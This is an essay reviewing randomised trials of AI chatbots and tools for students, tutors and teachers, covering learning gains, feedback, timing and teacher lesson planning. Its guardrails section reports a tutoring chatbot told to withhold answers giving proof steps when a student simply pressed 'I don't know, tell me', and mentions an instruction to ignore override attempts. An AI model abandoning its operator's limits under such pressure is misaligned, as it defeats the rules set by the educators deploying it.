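Neither the test result nor the essay result from the second week quite reaches the usual cut-off for statistical significance. On the first test, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules, and excluding students who admitted to this reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second week, so that smaller gain is more trustworthy in this respect. The students were also unusually well prepared, with an average SAT score of 1386, and a struggling ninth-grader might use the same 35 minutes very differently.

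In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) got a similar result with 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, at Texas A&M University. They studied how large language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%, a gap of roughly a third of an SD.

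This trial has bigger problems than the one at Middlebury. Twenty students dropped out of the comparison group and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group. Anand and Idan analysed only those who finished, which could have biased the result in either direction. Students could also bring a page of notes to the exam, and nothing stopped the ChatGPT group from getting help with theirs. The subject was language models, so the ChatGPT group got first-hand experience of the topic while studying it.

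Gains from AI support don't always carry over to an exam, even when the AI is designed for studying. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) gave 153 students in a Carnegie Mellon University course on mathematical proofs access to an AI system either early or late in the term. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the late group's. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the next exam, which students took without AI. The paper seems to be a fuller account of a trial that was already in the March review.

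In England, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 students aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using an AI chatbot, taking notes or doing both. Students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. Most classrooms already have pens and paper, so comparing the chatbot with note-taking is a fairer test for a school than comparing it with doing nothing.

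AI feedback on students' own writing has a better record. In the Brazilian trial by Ferman and colleagues, the older essay software raised scores on an important writing exam. Adding human graders didn't raise them further, although students thought the human feedback was better. Meyer and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's comments on English essays with teachers' comments for 391 German students in grades 10 and 11, and found no significant difference in the quality of students' revisions or later writing. If the AI comments are as good as teachers' comments, they would help a teacher with 120 essays to mark, even if students don't learn more from them.

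### Whether the type of use explains the results

It makes sense that students learn more when AI explains something than when it does the work. A student who asks why carbon capture is expensive still has to understand the answer and put it into an essay, while one who asks AI to write the essay can hand it in without knowing anything about the subject.

The Middlebury results partly fit this account. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for. Students who mostly had it write for them scored 1.50 SD above the average without AI on the first essay, but lost that advantage a week later when working alone. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept most of their lead on the test.

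But only 9% of the AI users, about six or seven people, mostly had ChatGPT write for them. Students who had used ChatGPT for both explaining and writing had the biggest lead on the first test, 0.58 SD, which the simple explanation wouldn't predict.

The students also chose how to use the tool. Those who had ChatGPT write the whole essay may have been tired or bored by the topic, blockchain, and would have learned less anyway. The Carnegie Mellon trial has the same problem. Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score 3.02 points lower, but Chen and colleagues also found that less confident students used the chatbot more. They adjusted for confidence and earlier exam scores, which helps, but a student who has recently fallen behind may both ask for more help and do badly on the exam.

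A direct test would randomly assign students to have AI either write their essays or explain the topic, and make sure they stuck to it, but none of these trials did that. Researchers have instead encouraged randomly chosen students to use AI in a particular way. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool, but only some students had a prompt, written advice or a note-taking task that encouraged them to do more of the thinking. In four, those students did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In the other two, they did no better.

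This is decent evidence that steering helps compared with leaving students alone with a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the AI itself helped. Two of the four successes are the trials in Türkiye and England. In Türkiye, students with GPT Tutor did better than those with GPT Base, but only as well as those with a textbook. In England, students who used the chatbot and took notes did better than those who only used the chatbot, but so did students who took notes without it.

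How long students work may matter about as much as how they use AI. The trials at Middlebury and Texas A&M both found gains. At Middlebury, most students used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent about as long as those without. At Texas A&M, everyone had to work at least three hours a day. In Barcaui's experiment, students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner and learned less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI users who rushed through their homework accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as them.

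The Turkish trial fits this less well, because practice time was fixed and students with GPT Base still did worse. Students who copy an answer in ten seconds may not use the time left over to think about maths. Students in the trial also had a good reason to copy, since the practice problems counted towards their grades.

The tasks also differed. Students at Middlebury and Texas A&M mainly had to learn facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain. Students in Türkiye had to learn to solve problems, which takes practice that they miss when a chatbot solves the problems for them.

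### Hints, answers and guardrails

Schools can choose which AI tool students use, even though they can't monitor every conversation. Fesler and colleagues preferred tutoring chatbots largely because of the Turkish trial, but two of the later studies make the case for these chatbots less certain.

Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. The students were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some immediately got the correct answer with an explanation. Others first got encouragement, prompts and hints, and saw the answer only at the end. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher on the test afterwards, although those who got hints first put in more mental effort and felt more encouraged and more independent.

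So difficulty doesn't always help students learn. Beginners often learn best from worked examples, while people who already know the subject learn more by solving problems themselves, a finding called the expertise reversal effect. If Cao's students were new to the material, hints may have left them guessing when a clear explanation would have taught them something. The chatbot also gave feedback on answers students had already submitted, whereas the Turkish students could ask GPT Base for the solution before trying the problem.

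In the other study, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) had 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 study physics or English with a GPT-4o chatbot. Some used ordinary ChatGPT, while others used a version with added prompts about either learning strategies or why the material was useful. Neither set of prompts improved students' knowledge, interest or effort, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to them. Walker and colleagues point out that the added prompts didn't change what the chatbot taught about physics or English. Teachers in the Türkiye study had done much more work, writing a solution and a list of likely mistakes for every practice problem.

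Studies of Socratic chatbots, which ask questions instead of giving answers, are also inconclusive. Kao and colleagues (2025) had 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan do science activities with either ChatGPT's Study Mode, feedback from classmates, or no extra help, and the AI group did best on argumentation and critical thinking. Blasco and Charisi (2025) tried a Socratic chatbot with high school students in Belgium and Spain, who engaged with it more than with one that answered directly but found it less helpful. In another part of their experiment, students did better when the chatbot showed its reasoning step by step than when it gave only the solution. Together with Cao's result, this makes "never give the answer" rules look too simple, because a full explanation may be fine in some cases even though a bare answer usually isn't.

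Students can also get past a guardrail by pressing for an answer. The Carnegie Mellon chatbot had instructions to avoid giving final answers or complete proof steps. In one conversation reproduced by Chen and colleagues, a student answered its guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me", and it supplied the next step. When the student then demanded the answer, it supplied the following step too. GPT-4 in Türkiye had stricter instructions, including one to ignore students' attempts to override them, and it usually followed them.

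The Carnegie Mellon students had a second tool, which commented on a proof only after they submitted an attempt. Students who used it more did not tend to score lower on exams, and Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of tool over an open-ended chatbot. Their reasoning is plausible, but students chose which tool to use, so the trial doesn't show that the feedback tool is better for learning.

A human can also act as the guardrail. In the UK trial by Google and Eedi, tutors checked every message the AI sent to students. These students did at least as well as students who chatted with human tutors alone, and they did better on problems from new topics. The result is encouraging, but the safeguard would be expensive if every chatbot needed a tutor to check its messages.

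### Choosing the next problem

Most AI tutors respond only when a student asks something. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI can help by choosing what students practise. They ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which gave hints and avoided giving answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and a program picked problems for the other half.

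The program estimated how well each student had mastered the current topic and how fast they were learning. After each problem, it updated the estimate based on how many serious attempts the student had needed and the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code meant was a better sign than repeatedly asking for the answer. The program then simulated many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, chose the one that should teach the student most, and assigned the first problem in it. It repeated the process when the student finished that problem.

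The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. The rest were excluded for reasons such as dropping out or cheating, at similar rates in both groups. Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, the gain equals as much as six to nine months of schooling. That is longer than the course lasted, so the conversion probably shouldn't be taken literally. An effect of 0.15 SD is medium on Kraft's scale, and good for a change that took no extra teaching time. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalised problems spent more time on them and made more attempts. The researchers think this engagement explains the gain, but they can't be sure because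 they didn't assign engagement at random.

The trial did not test whether the chatbot itself was useful, since every student had it. The results suggest that a tutor can help by choosing the right problem as well as by explaining it. A trial in US middle schools also found that the rules for moving on to the next problem affected an AI tutor's results.

### When to offer help

If struggling with a problem is good for students, making them wait for AI should help. Walker and colleagues summarise six experiments on timing, and they don't agree:

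| Students | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 334 at university in Germany, economics | Chatbot at once, after ten minutes, or never | Immediate access did best and no access did worst |
| 391 in German high schools, English essays | AI feedback at once or after a delay | No significant difference in writing |
| 148 adults online in the US, coding | AI feedback at once or after a delay | More complex code after a delay |
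| 97 graduate students in the US, debugging | AI hints on demand, only after an attempt, or never | No significant difference on a later test |
| 90 at university in the US, programming | Tutor steps in unasked or waits for a request | No significant difference |
| 105 at university in Spain, reading | A program controls access, unlimited access, or no access | Controlled access beat unlimited access but not no access |

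The Spanish result is a bit like the Turkish one, because in both, limiting the AI fixed a problem that came with using it. The coding experiment, by Morris and Maes (2026), is the only one in which a simple delay seemed to help. Longer waits led people to write more complex code, which the update's main text describes as better quality. But complex code can be harder to maintain, so complexity alone may not show that the code was better.

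The experiment with graduate students, by Singh and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing many teachers' advice to try it yourself first. Students who had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's did write better hints, but they didn't do significantly better on the later test. With 97 students in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the advice may still be right.

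### AI in ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone

In most of these experiments, students worked individually on a screen, but in a trial that Google and Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone, they worked in pairs. The trial included 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8, whose teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The pairs started with prepared prompts and worked towards goals their teacher set, and the class discussed the work together. Compared with normal teaching, maths scores rose by 0.258 SD, which is large by Kraft's standards.

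The trial compared the whole package with ordinary lessons, so pair work and class discussion might have raised scores without any AI. A trial that gave the other classes the same lesson plan with a worksheet instead of the AI tool would help separate the effects. Still, the result shows that an AI tool can be part of a package that works in real classrooms and doesn't depend on students being disciplined enough to use a chatbot well on their own.

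Students who were already better at maths gained more, but in Taipei it was the beginners who benefited, so the experiments don't show whether AI generally narrows or widens gaps between students. Anand and Idan think the important difference is skill in using AI, meaning writing good prompts and checking the output. In their trial, students with more of this skill gained more from ChatGPT, while grades made no difference. But their paper is inconsistent about how they measured the skill. They list it among the things students rated in a survey, but elsewhere say they inferred it from behaviour.

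They also gave some of the less experienced students a roadmap of topics to study in order. Those students averaged 45% on the exam, against 38% for similar students with ChatGPT alone. Walker and colleagues call this improvement significant in their main text, but it wasn't statistically significant by the usual cut-off. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

### What students thought of the tools

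Students often like AI tools that don't help them learn more. The English students preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it was more helpful, even though it left them with the lowest scores. In Germany, Henze and colleagues (2026) had 50 trainee teachers analyse physics data with a chatbot or with Excel. The chatbot users enjoyed it more, but the two groups learned about the same amount.

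The Turkish students misjudged their own results. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. At Middlebury, students who had used AI estimated that it had helped them by about 3 percentage points a week later, close to the real figure of 3.9. The students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

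A school therefore can't judge a pilot by asking students whether the chatbot helped. A satisfaction survey would have made GPT Tutor look better than its exam results did. Students' opinions still matter, because students won't learn from a tool they don't use, and a less stressful physics lesson is worthwhile if they learn as much.

Two experiments tested AI meant to make students feel better. Cachia and colleagues (2025) tested an AI well-being app in a six-week trial with 486 American undergraduates. The app improved students' resilience and sense of belonging but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Chan and colleagues (2026) had university students talk through social dilemmas with an AI companion every day for two weeks, and they became more confident in social situations than students who kept a journal. Neither study involved schoolchildren or provides much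 evidence about the effects of using ChatGPT for homework every night.

### How long the effects last

The longest gap between using AI and taking a test that Walker and colleagues report for these experiments is 45 days, in Barcaui's study. The gap was a week at Middlebury and almost nothing in Türkiye. The trials in Brazil, Taipei and Sierra Leone ran for much longer, from eight weeks to a school year, but an exam at the end of a long course doesn't show what students remember the following year.

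A gain can fade even within one term. In the online economics course in Türkiye with nearly 29,000 undergraduates, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) sent some students personal messages written by GPT-4o, with feedback, encouragement and study advice. These students' midterm scores rose slightly, but their final exam scores were not significantly higher. The messages also led more students to take the final. If those extra students were weaker than average, they would have lowered the group's average score and hidden some of the messages' benefit.

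## What the experiments found when teachers and tutors used AI

Only 12 of the 52 papers in the Stanford review concern tools for educators. Some of these tools suggest what a tutor could type to a student during a session, some write worksheets for later lessons, and others report on lessons after they end. In an American trial, more students passed their end-of-lesson quizzes when their tutors had AI suggestions, and the gain was largest among students of the weakest tutors. In a Turkish trial, however, students whose teachers had an AI assistant were less motivated than other students, and those with weaker teachers also scored lower in exams.

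### Suggestions in the middle of a lesson

Tutor CoPilot is a button in the chat window of an online tutoring platform. Suppose a fourth-grader writes that 3/8 is bigger than 1/2 because 3 is bigger than 1, and the tutor isn't sure what to say. When the tutor presses the button, the software replaces the names in up to ten recent messages with placeholders and sends the messages to a language model, along with the lesson topic and a teaching strategy such as giving a hint. The model returns a possible reply, perhaps a question about how many eighths make a half. The tutor can send it, edit it, ask for another or pick a different strategy, and the student never deals with the AI directly.

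*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the tool in nine schools in a southern US district. The students were in grades 3 to 8 and had scored below grade level on the state test the year before. The researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors, half to get the tool and half to tutor as usual. When the two-month study began in spring 2024, 782 tutors remained, split almost evenly between the groups. They worked with about 1,800 students.

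The main outcome was the exit ticket, a short quiz that students have to pass before they can move on to the next lesson:

| Tutors | Students passing without Tutor CoPilot | Students passing with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% | 7 points |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% | 9 points |

The ratings came from the tutoring company, whose staff had watched a sample of each tutor's sessions before the trial. With the tool, the lowest-rated tutors got about the same results as the average tutor.

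Fesler and colleagues give the overall gain as 4 percentage points in the text of their Stanford review, while a table in the November update gives "4–14". These are estimates of two different effects, not the ends of a range. Students were 4 points more likely to pass if their tutor had access to the tool, whether or not the tutor used it. The estimated gain when tutors did use it was 14 points. Four is a bit under a third of 14, so tutors with access probably used the tool in only about three sessions out of ten.

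A district that buys the tool should expect a gain closer to 4 points. It might get more by persuading tutors to press the button more often, but the extra suggestions could come when tutors don't need them.

Wang and colleagues also used software to sort more than 550,000 chat messages by teaching strategy. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and more often got students to explain their reasoning. Tutors without it were more likely to give away the answer or offer general encouragement. These differences plausibly explain the higher pass rate. In interviews, tutors liked the tool's explanations but complained that they had to simplify some that were "too smart" for the student's grade.

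The trial found no significant gain on the end-of-year maths test. It wasn't well suited to detecting one, because it randomised tutors rather than students, and the analysis covered 4,136 sessions, little more than two per student. A couple of slightly better tutoring sessions would be unlikely to raise scores on a test that covers a year of maths. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, but that figure assumes tutors use it as rarely as they did in the trial.

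In the UK trial of LearnLM, a tutoring session began when a student got the first question of a unit wrong. The model received the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, and drafted replies for one of 17 tutors to check. In other sessions, the tutors wrote all the replies themselves.

After a session with LearnLM, students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives a plausible range for the difference between LearnLM and the tutors, from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM may therefore have had no advantage over the tutors, though Fesler and colleagues report the 5.5-point difference as a gain. The evidence that LearnLM did better than the written hints is much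 stronger.

The tutors rarely had to correct LearnLM's maths. A later check found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Pacing was the most common reason for changing a message, accounting for 44% of the edits. LearnLM would keep asking students to explain an answer when they already understood it and wanted to leave. About a fifth of the edits changed the tone, for example by greeting a student the tutor had helped before. Without these small changes, a bored 14-year-old may stop answering.

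This trial can't show whether LearnLM helps weaker tutors more, because it randomised sessions, not tutors. The same tutor might have the AI in one session and not in the next. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up new ways of questioning or explaining from LearnLM's drafts. If they also used these in sessions without the AI, the comparison would understate the AI's benefit.

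### How much time AI saves in lesson planning

The evidence that AI saves teachers time comes mainly from a trial in England by Roy and colleagues (2024). The trial included 259 teachers in 68 schools who taught science to Years 7 and 8 (about ages 11 to 13). For ten weeks, some teachers could use ChatGPT to prepare lessons, with a guide to using it, while the others prepared without AI. Those with ChatGPT mostly used it to write questions and quizzes.

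The teachers with ChatGPT saved an average of 25 minutes a week, or 31% of their preparation time, which implies that preparation normally took them about 80 minutes a week. Fesler and colleagues also report savings of 27% in the first five weeks and 31% in the next five. Those figures average slightly less than 31%, but the difference is too small to matter. Over the same period, the share of lessons for which teachers used ChatGPT fell from 39% to 29%. They may have learned which tasks it was good for and stopped using it for the rest.

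Experts then rated the lesson materials without knowing which teachers had used AI, and found no detectable difference in quality. The blind rating matters because a rater who dislikes AI might mark down a plan they knew came from ChatGPT. However, the experts judged only the materials, and a good plan can make a poor lesson if the teacher hasn't thought much about it.

When AI saves teachers time on a task, they don't necessarily work fewer hours. In Ferman and colleagues' Brazilian trial of essay software, teachers spent as many hours working at home as before, but they discussed more essays with students one to one. That seems like a good use of the time, although it wouldn't help a school that bought the software to reduce workload.

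### When teachers' AI use lowered motivation

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026) report a more worrying result in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. They gave some teachers in a chain of private middle and high schools in Türkiye a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot could draw on official curriculum materials and had ready-made options for lesson plans, homework, exams, feedback and common misunderstandings.

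In the experiment described in *The Classroom AI Reality Check* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments in 14 schools. They assigned whole departments because teachers in the same department often share materials. Some departments got the chatbot, some got the chatbot and weekly emails encouraging teachers to use it, and the rest carried on as usual. The experiment ran for about ten weeks in spring 2025, and the analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students.

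Students whose teachers had the chatbot rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Their confidence was also lower on average, but that difference could more easily be due to chance. Exam scores did not change significantly overall.

The chatbot's effect varied by teacher, which the overall result does not show. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* (2026) reports that among students of lower-performing teachers, the chatbot reduced exam scores by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. The drop in scores is medium-sized on Kraft's scale for education. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained a little.

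These numbers call for some caution because the researchers did not measure motivation before the experiment. If random assignment happened to put more of the less popular subjects in the chatbot group, students would have rated those courses lower anyway. Many students also scored near the top of the exam, where changes in learning barely affect the score. That could explain part of the difference between teachers, because a strong teacher's class might learn slightly less and still get nearly full marks.

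Many participants are also missing from the analysis. Sturgill's *GenAI Can Make Some Tasks Easier. But At What Cost?* (2026) reports that the experiment started with 24 schools, and Edutopia's *With AI Lessons, Students Sense Your Absence* (2026) reports more than 500 teachers. Losing ten whole schools would do little harm to the comparison if departments in the remaining schools were still split at random. It would be more serious if individual teachers had left because they disliked the chatbot.

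However, teachers in the comparison group could use ChatGPT or any other AI. The trial therefore compares a custom-built chatbot with whatever teachers were already doing, which probably included some AI. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Sungu as saying that the results might therefore understate the risks.

### Whether the students knew

According to Walker and colleagues, students in Türkiye were less motivated when their teachers used AI, even though nobody told them about it. Some may have guessed, but teachers can't count on avoiding the problem by keeping quiet. This differs from Meltzer's article on the November update, whose headline told teachers not to let the kids know about their AI-generated lesson plans and whose summary says that motivation can suffer "when students know their teachers used AI".

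Edutopia is more accurate in reporting that students don't need to know AI was used to make a lesson, but it also claims that they intuit the difference between AI lessons and human ones. The researchers did not watch any lessons or examine the materials, and a student can find a worksheet dull without sensing who or what wrote it.

There is little evidence that labeling feedback as human or AI makes much difference by itself. In the coding experiment by Morris and Maes, everyone got the same AI-written feedback, though some believed a person had written it. Those people engaged with it slightly more, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. But adults paid to learn coding online may not care much who is helping them, and a student who has known a teacher for years might react more strongly.

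Sungu suspects that AI material lacks the teacher's own voice. For example, a history teacher who always explains inflation with the price of a football ticket may hand out an accurate but generic page on the topic. De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, finds another of the researchers' explanations more relevant. Planning a lesson makes teachers think about what students will misunderstand and which example to use, and a teacher who skips this work may be less prepared when a student asks a question.

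Teachers' use of the chatbot fits both explanations. About two-thirds of their conversations produced materials such as notes, homework and exams, and only 16% dealt with things like misunderstandings or adapting work for different students. The typical conversation had two prompts, which suggests that teachers accepted the chatbot's first or second version. They may have rewritten it afterwards in another program, which the chatbot's records wouldn't show.

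The loss of motivation was greater among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the experiment. Those teachers also became more pessimistic about AI during the term, while teachers who had used it less became more optimistic. Perhaps people are impressed at first and notice the faults later. But prior use wasn't randomly assigned, so the heavy users may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

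The English and Turkish trials could both be right, because they measured different outcomes. Roy and colleagues measured time and the quality of the materials, and Sungu and colleagues measured students' motivation and scores. If both are right, teachers would benefit from the saved time while students would be worse off. Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf has different incentives. No study in the review has measured both time saved and student outcomes for the same lesson-planning tool, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

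Results from Colombia may eventually be more favourable. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?* describes Shaia, a platform that helps teachers prepare lessons, tracks their progress through the plan in class and gives them feedback afterwards. The organisation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* reports that halfway through the project, students in schools with Shaia averaged 34.8% on a test, against 31.6% in the other schools. The organisation doesn't treat this as a final result, and the study is not among the review's 52. In data from before the project, students did better when their teachers spent more time planning. This is only a correlation, but it's a reason to be careful about which parts of planning to cut.

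### Reports on teaching and on students' progress

Some tools give teachers feedback after a lesson. TeachFX analyses lesson recordings and sends teachers feedback through an app and a weekly email. In a five-month trial with 369 American maths and science teachers, Demszky and colleagues (2025) used it to give feedback on "focusing questions", which probe what a student is thinking (for example, "How did you get 12?" rather than "So is it 12?"). Teachers who got the feedback asked 20% more of these questions, but it had no discernible effect on how much students talked or on their reasoning.

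An earlier trial by Demszky and colleagues (2023) gave similar feedback to 414 instructors on an online platform. The software tracked how often instructors built on what a student had said. Those who received the feedback did this 10% more often than those who didn't and talked 5% less, and their students had a better experience of the programme. These results show that automated feedback can change how people teach, but not whether students then learn more.

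Better evidence on learning comes from South Korea, where Kim and colleagues (2021) studied 234 home tutors and 2,220 students. For 12 weeks, some of the tutors got a weekly report on how their students had performed, how they had spent their time and what they found difficult. Their students did significantly better academically. Some tutors seemed to suffer from "technology overload" and benefited less.

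Smart glasses gave teachers the fastest reports. In a study by Holstein and colleagues (2018), American middle school students worked with a tutoring program while their teacher walked around wearing glasses that showed who was struggling. The teacher could notice a quiet student who was stuck as easily as one with a raised hand. Teachers spent more time with students who had started out behind, and the gap between weaker and stronger students narrowed. The study was small for a classroom trial, with 286 students but only eight teachers and one hour of work over two lessons.

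A much larger trial gave less impressive results. Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, an online platform for setting and marking maths assignments. For eight weeks, all of them got the usual reports on students' work, and some could also ask for an AI summary. It listed common gaps in the class's knowledge, named students who might need help and recommended concepts to review.

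Students whose teachers received the summaries started and finished more assignments, but class scores did not improve. How the summaries worked is unclear, because the teachers' recorded activity on the platform didn't change significantly. They may have acted on the summaries away from the screen, for instance by reminding students in class about homework. The extra assignments may also have come from weaker students, whose marks would lower the average and hide a small improvement.

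### Comments on students' work

AI can also draft comments for a teacher to check before students see them. Walker and colleagues describe two such trials, both at American universities and each with only 11 teaching assistants. In an economics course with 354 students, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model suggest comments on each essay, based on the marking criteria. The teaching assistants could adopt, edit or discard these. With the suggestions, they gave better feedback, and nearly twice as much of it, in about the same time.

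Students who got the AI-assisted comments wrote better revisions, but they did not score significantly higher on a later test. The comments may have helped them fix that essay without teaching them much they could use in the next one. The AI assistance was still worthwhile, because it improved the feedback and took no extra time.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in a machine-learning course with 88 students. After marking a piece of work, the teaching assistants saw an optional AI-drafted comment. The drafts made them about 11 percentage points more likely to leave feedback, and their comments were longer. Students found the comments about as useful as those written without AI.

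In their summary of this research, Walker and colleagues write that educators gave more and better feedback "without spending more time on the task". That describes the economics trial well. In the machine-learning course, assistants wrote longer comments and spent about the same time per character, so each comment probably took longer to write. AI seems to have led those assistants to do more work, which is useful if they had been skipping feedback but doesn't save them time.

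### Why AI helped weaker tutors but not weaker teachers

After the March review, it was reasonable to hope that AI would help the weakest educators most and so narrow the gap between good and bad teaching. The results from Türkiye make that much less certain. The two trials differ in so many ways that there are several possible reasons for the contrast:

| | Tutor CoPilot in the US | Chatbot in Türkiye |
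|---|---|---|
| Typical request | A reply to one student | Materials for a whole class |
| Training | Two to three weeks, including role-play | One hour |
| Sign of a weaker educator | Low ratings from observers | Classes with lower marks than colleagues' classes |
| Main test of learning | Quiz after the lesson | External exam |
| Result for students of weaker educators | 9 points more likely to pass | Scores 0.129 SD lower |

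The most convincing explanation is that a single reply is easier to judge than a set of lesson materials. A tutor can see the student's mistake and tell fairly quickly whether a suggested question addresses it. To judge a two-page worksheet, a teacher has to know what the class learned last month, which problems are too hard and what students will need for the next topic. Weaker teachers are probably worse at this, so they may hand out material that a stronger teacher would rewrite. Sungu suspects this, but the researchers did not look at what teachers did with the material.

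The tools also replaced different things. Without an AI suggestion, a weak tutor who gets stuck may say "Good try!" or simply give the answer, so almost any sensible question would be an improvement. The Turkish teachers already had lessons, textbooks and colleagues, so AI material may have replaced something better. Tutor CoPilot pushes tutors towards good habits by drawing on experienced teachers' accounts of how they respond to mistakes. The Turkish chatbot also had options for dealing with misunderstandings, but teachers seldom chose them.

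Training could also matter. Tutors practised with Tutor CoPilot in pairs, with one playing the student, before they used it in real lessons. An hour's introduction may be enough to learn how to operate an AI tool, but probably not to learn when to reject its suggestions.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. Tutor CoPilot's gains were on a quiz right after the lesson, and it had no significant effect on the end-of-year test, which is more like the Turkish exam. The two trials also defined "weaker" differently. Observers had watched the American tutors at work, whereas the Turkish teachers counted as lower-performing because their classes had lower marks than others in the same department. Some of them may have been good teachers with difficult classes. In that case, the finding could mean that AI materials are worse for struggling students, whoever teaches them.

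Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies don't isolate which of these differences matters. None of the 12 educator papers compares a tool that writes materials with one that comments on a teacher's own draft, and none randomly assigns teachers to revise AI material or use it unchanged. Researchers could test this within one school system by giving every teacher the same chatbot and requiring a randomly chosen half to write their own outline first. If weaker teachers' students did better in that half, it would suggest that teachers' own thinking matters more than the tool.

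It is also unclear how using AI affects educators' own skills. Tutors might learn to ask better questions by seeing hundreds of good ones, or they might stop trying to think of their own. In the March review, Demszky argues for tools that build teachers' abilities and warns that automating their tasks could make them less skilled. Researchers could test this directly by taking Tutor CoPilot away from half the tutors after a year and seeing whose students did better. Wang and colleagues say they plan to study how well tutors retain these skills.

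## Causal studies of students in US schools, from none to a handful

Researchers have now run two randomised trials of AI tutors in ordinary American lessons, both in the same Tennessee county. In one, maths scores rose slightly, probably because students practised more rather than because of the AI. In the other, students with the AI did no better overall on a test a week later. Only the second trial is among the five US K-12 student studies in the November update. The other four cover a laboratory session, years of data from a maths program, and two districts where some schools used an AI tool for English.

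### Whether the March count of zero was right

The count was right for student-facing tools. The trials of Tutor CoPilot and the smart glasses also measured how much American students learned, but the March review listed them under educators because a tutor or teacher used the AI. People who repeat the figure often omit that it covers only student-facing tools. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), a blog post from a group that funds research on tutoring, states that none of the 20 studies took place in American K-12 settings, but four did.

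The count also leaves out older, rule-based software, such as the maths programs schools have long used that mark answers and show pre-written hints. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point out in *One Click Away* that experiments with such programs usually find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. Several of those experiments took place in the US.

*Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023), which predates the review, is harder to classify. It reports a quasi-experiment in three urban middle schools with many low-income students, two in Pennsylvania (125 and 75 students) and one in California (385 students). Some students used only maths software, while others also had human tutors assisted by AI. Those with tutors used the software more and became more proficient, and weaker students may have gained most.

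The March review was right not to count this as a study of a student-facing tool. Both groups had the software, so the comparison measures what the tutors added. The case for counting it as an educator study is stronger, since the tutors worked from an AI dashboard, although the results came from the software's own records.

The March review covered papers published up to September 2025, and two of the studies that Walker and colleagues added in November seem to have first appeared that September. One tested Google's Learn Your Way, and the other tested an English tool called Coursemojo in Tennessee. If the repository had picked them up in time, the review's count could have been one or two instead of zero.

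### One maths lesson with an AI tutor

The largest randomised trial of the five took place in Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested NUMI, a maths practice program they had built for the purpose. In March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools used it for one lesson. All had the same videos and problems. When students without AI got a problem wrong, they saw a worked solution. Those with AI instead got a tutor that took them through the solution step by step, and they could ask for help with the first step before answering.

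Since everything else was the same, the trial shows what AI adds to a decent practice program. Most AI trials can't show this, because the comparison group gets different materials or no software.

The researchers also randomly assigned about half the students to a mastery rule, which required them to answer three problems in a row correctly before moving on. Students who can skip ahead after a mistake have little reason to listen to a tutor, but under the mastery rule it doesn't help much to click through an explanation without reading it, because they have to solve the next problem alone.

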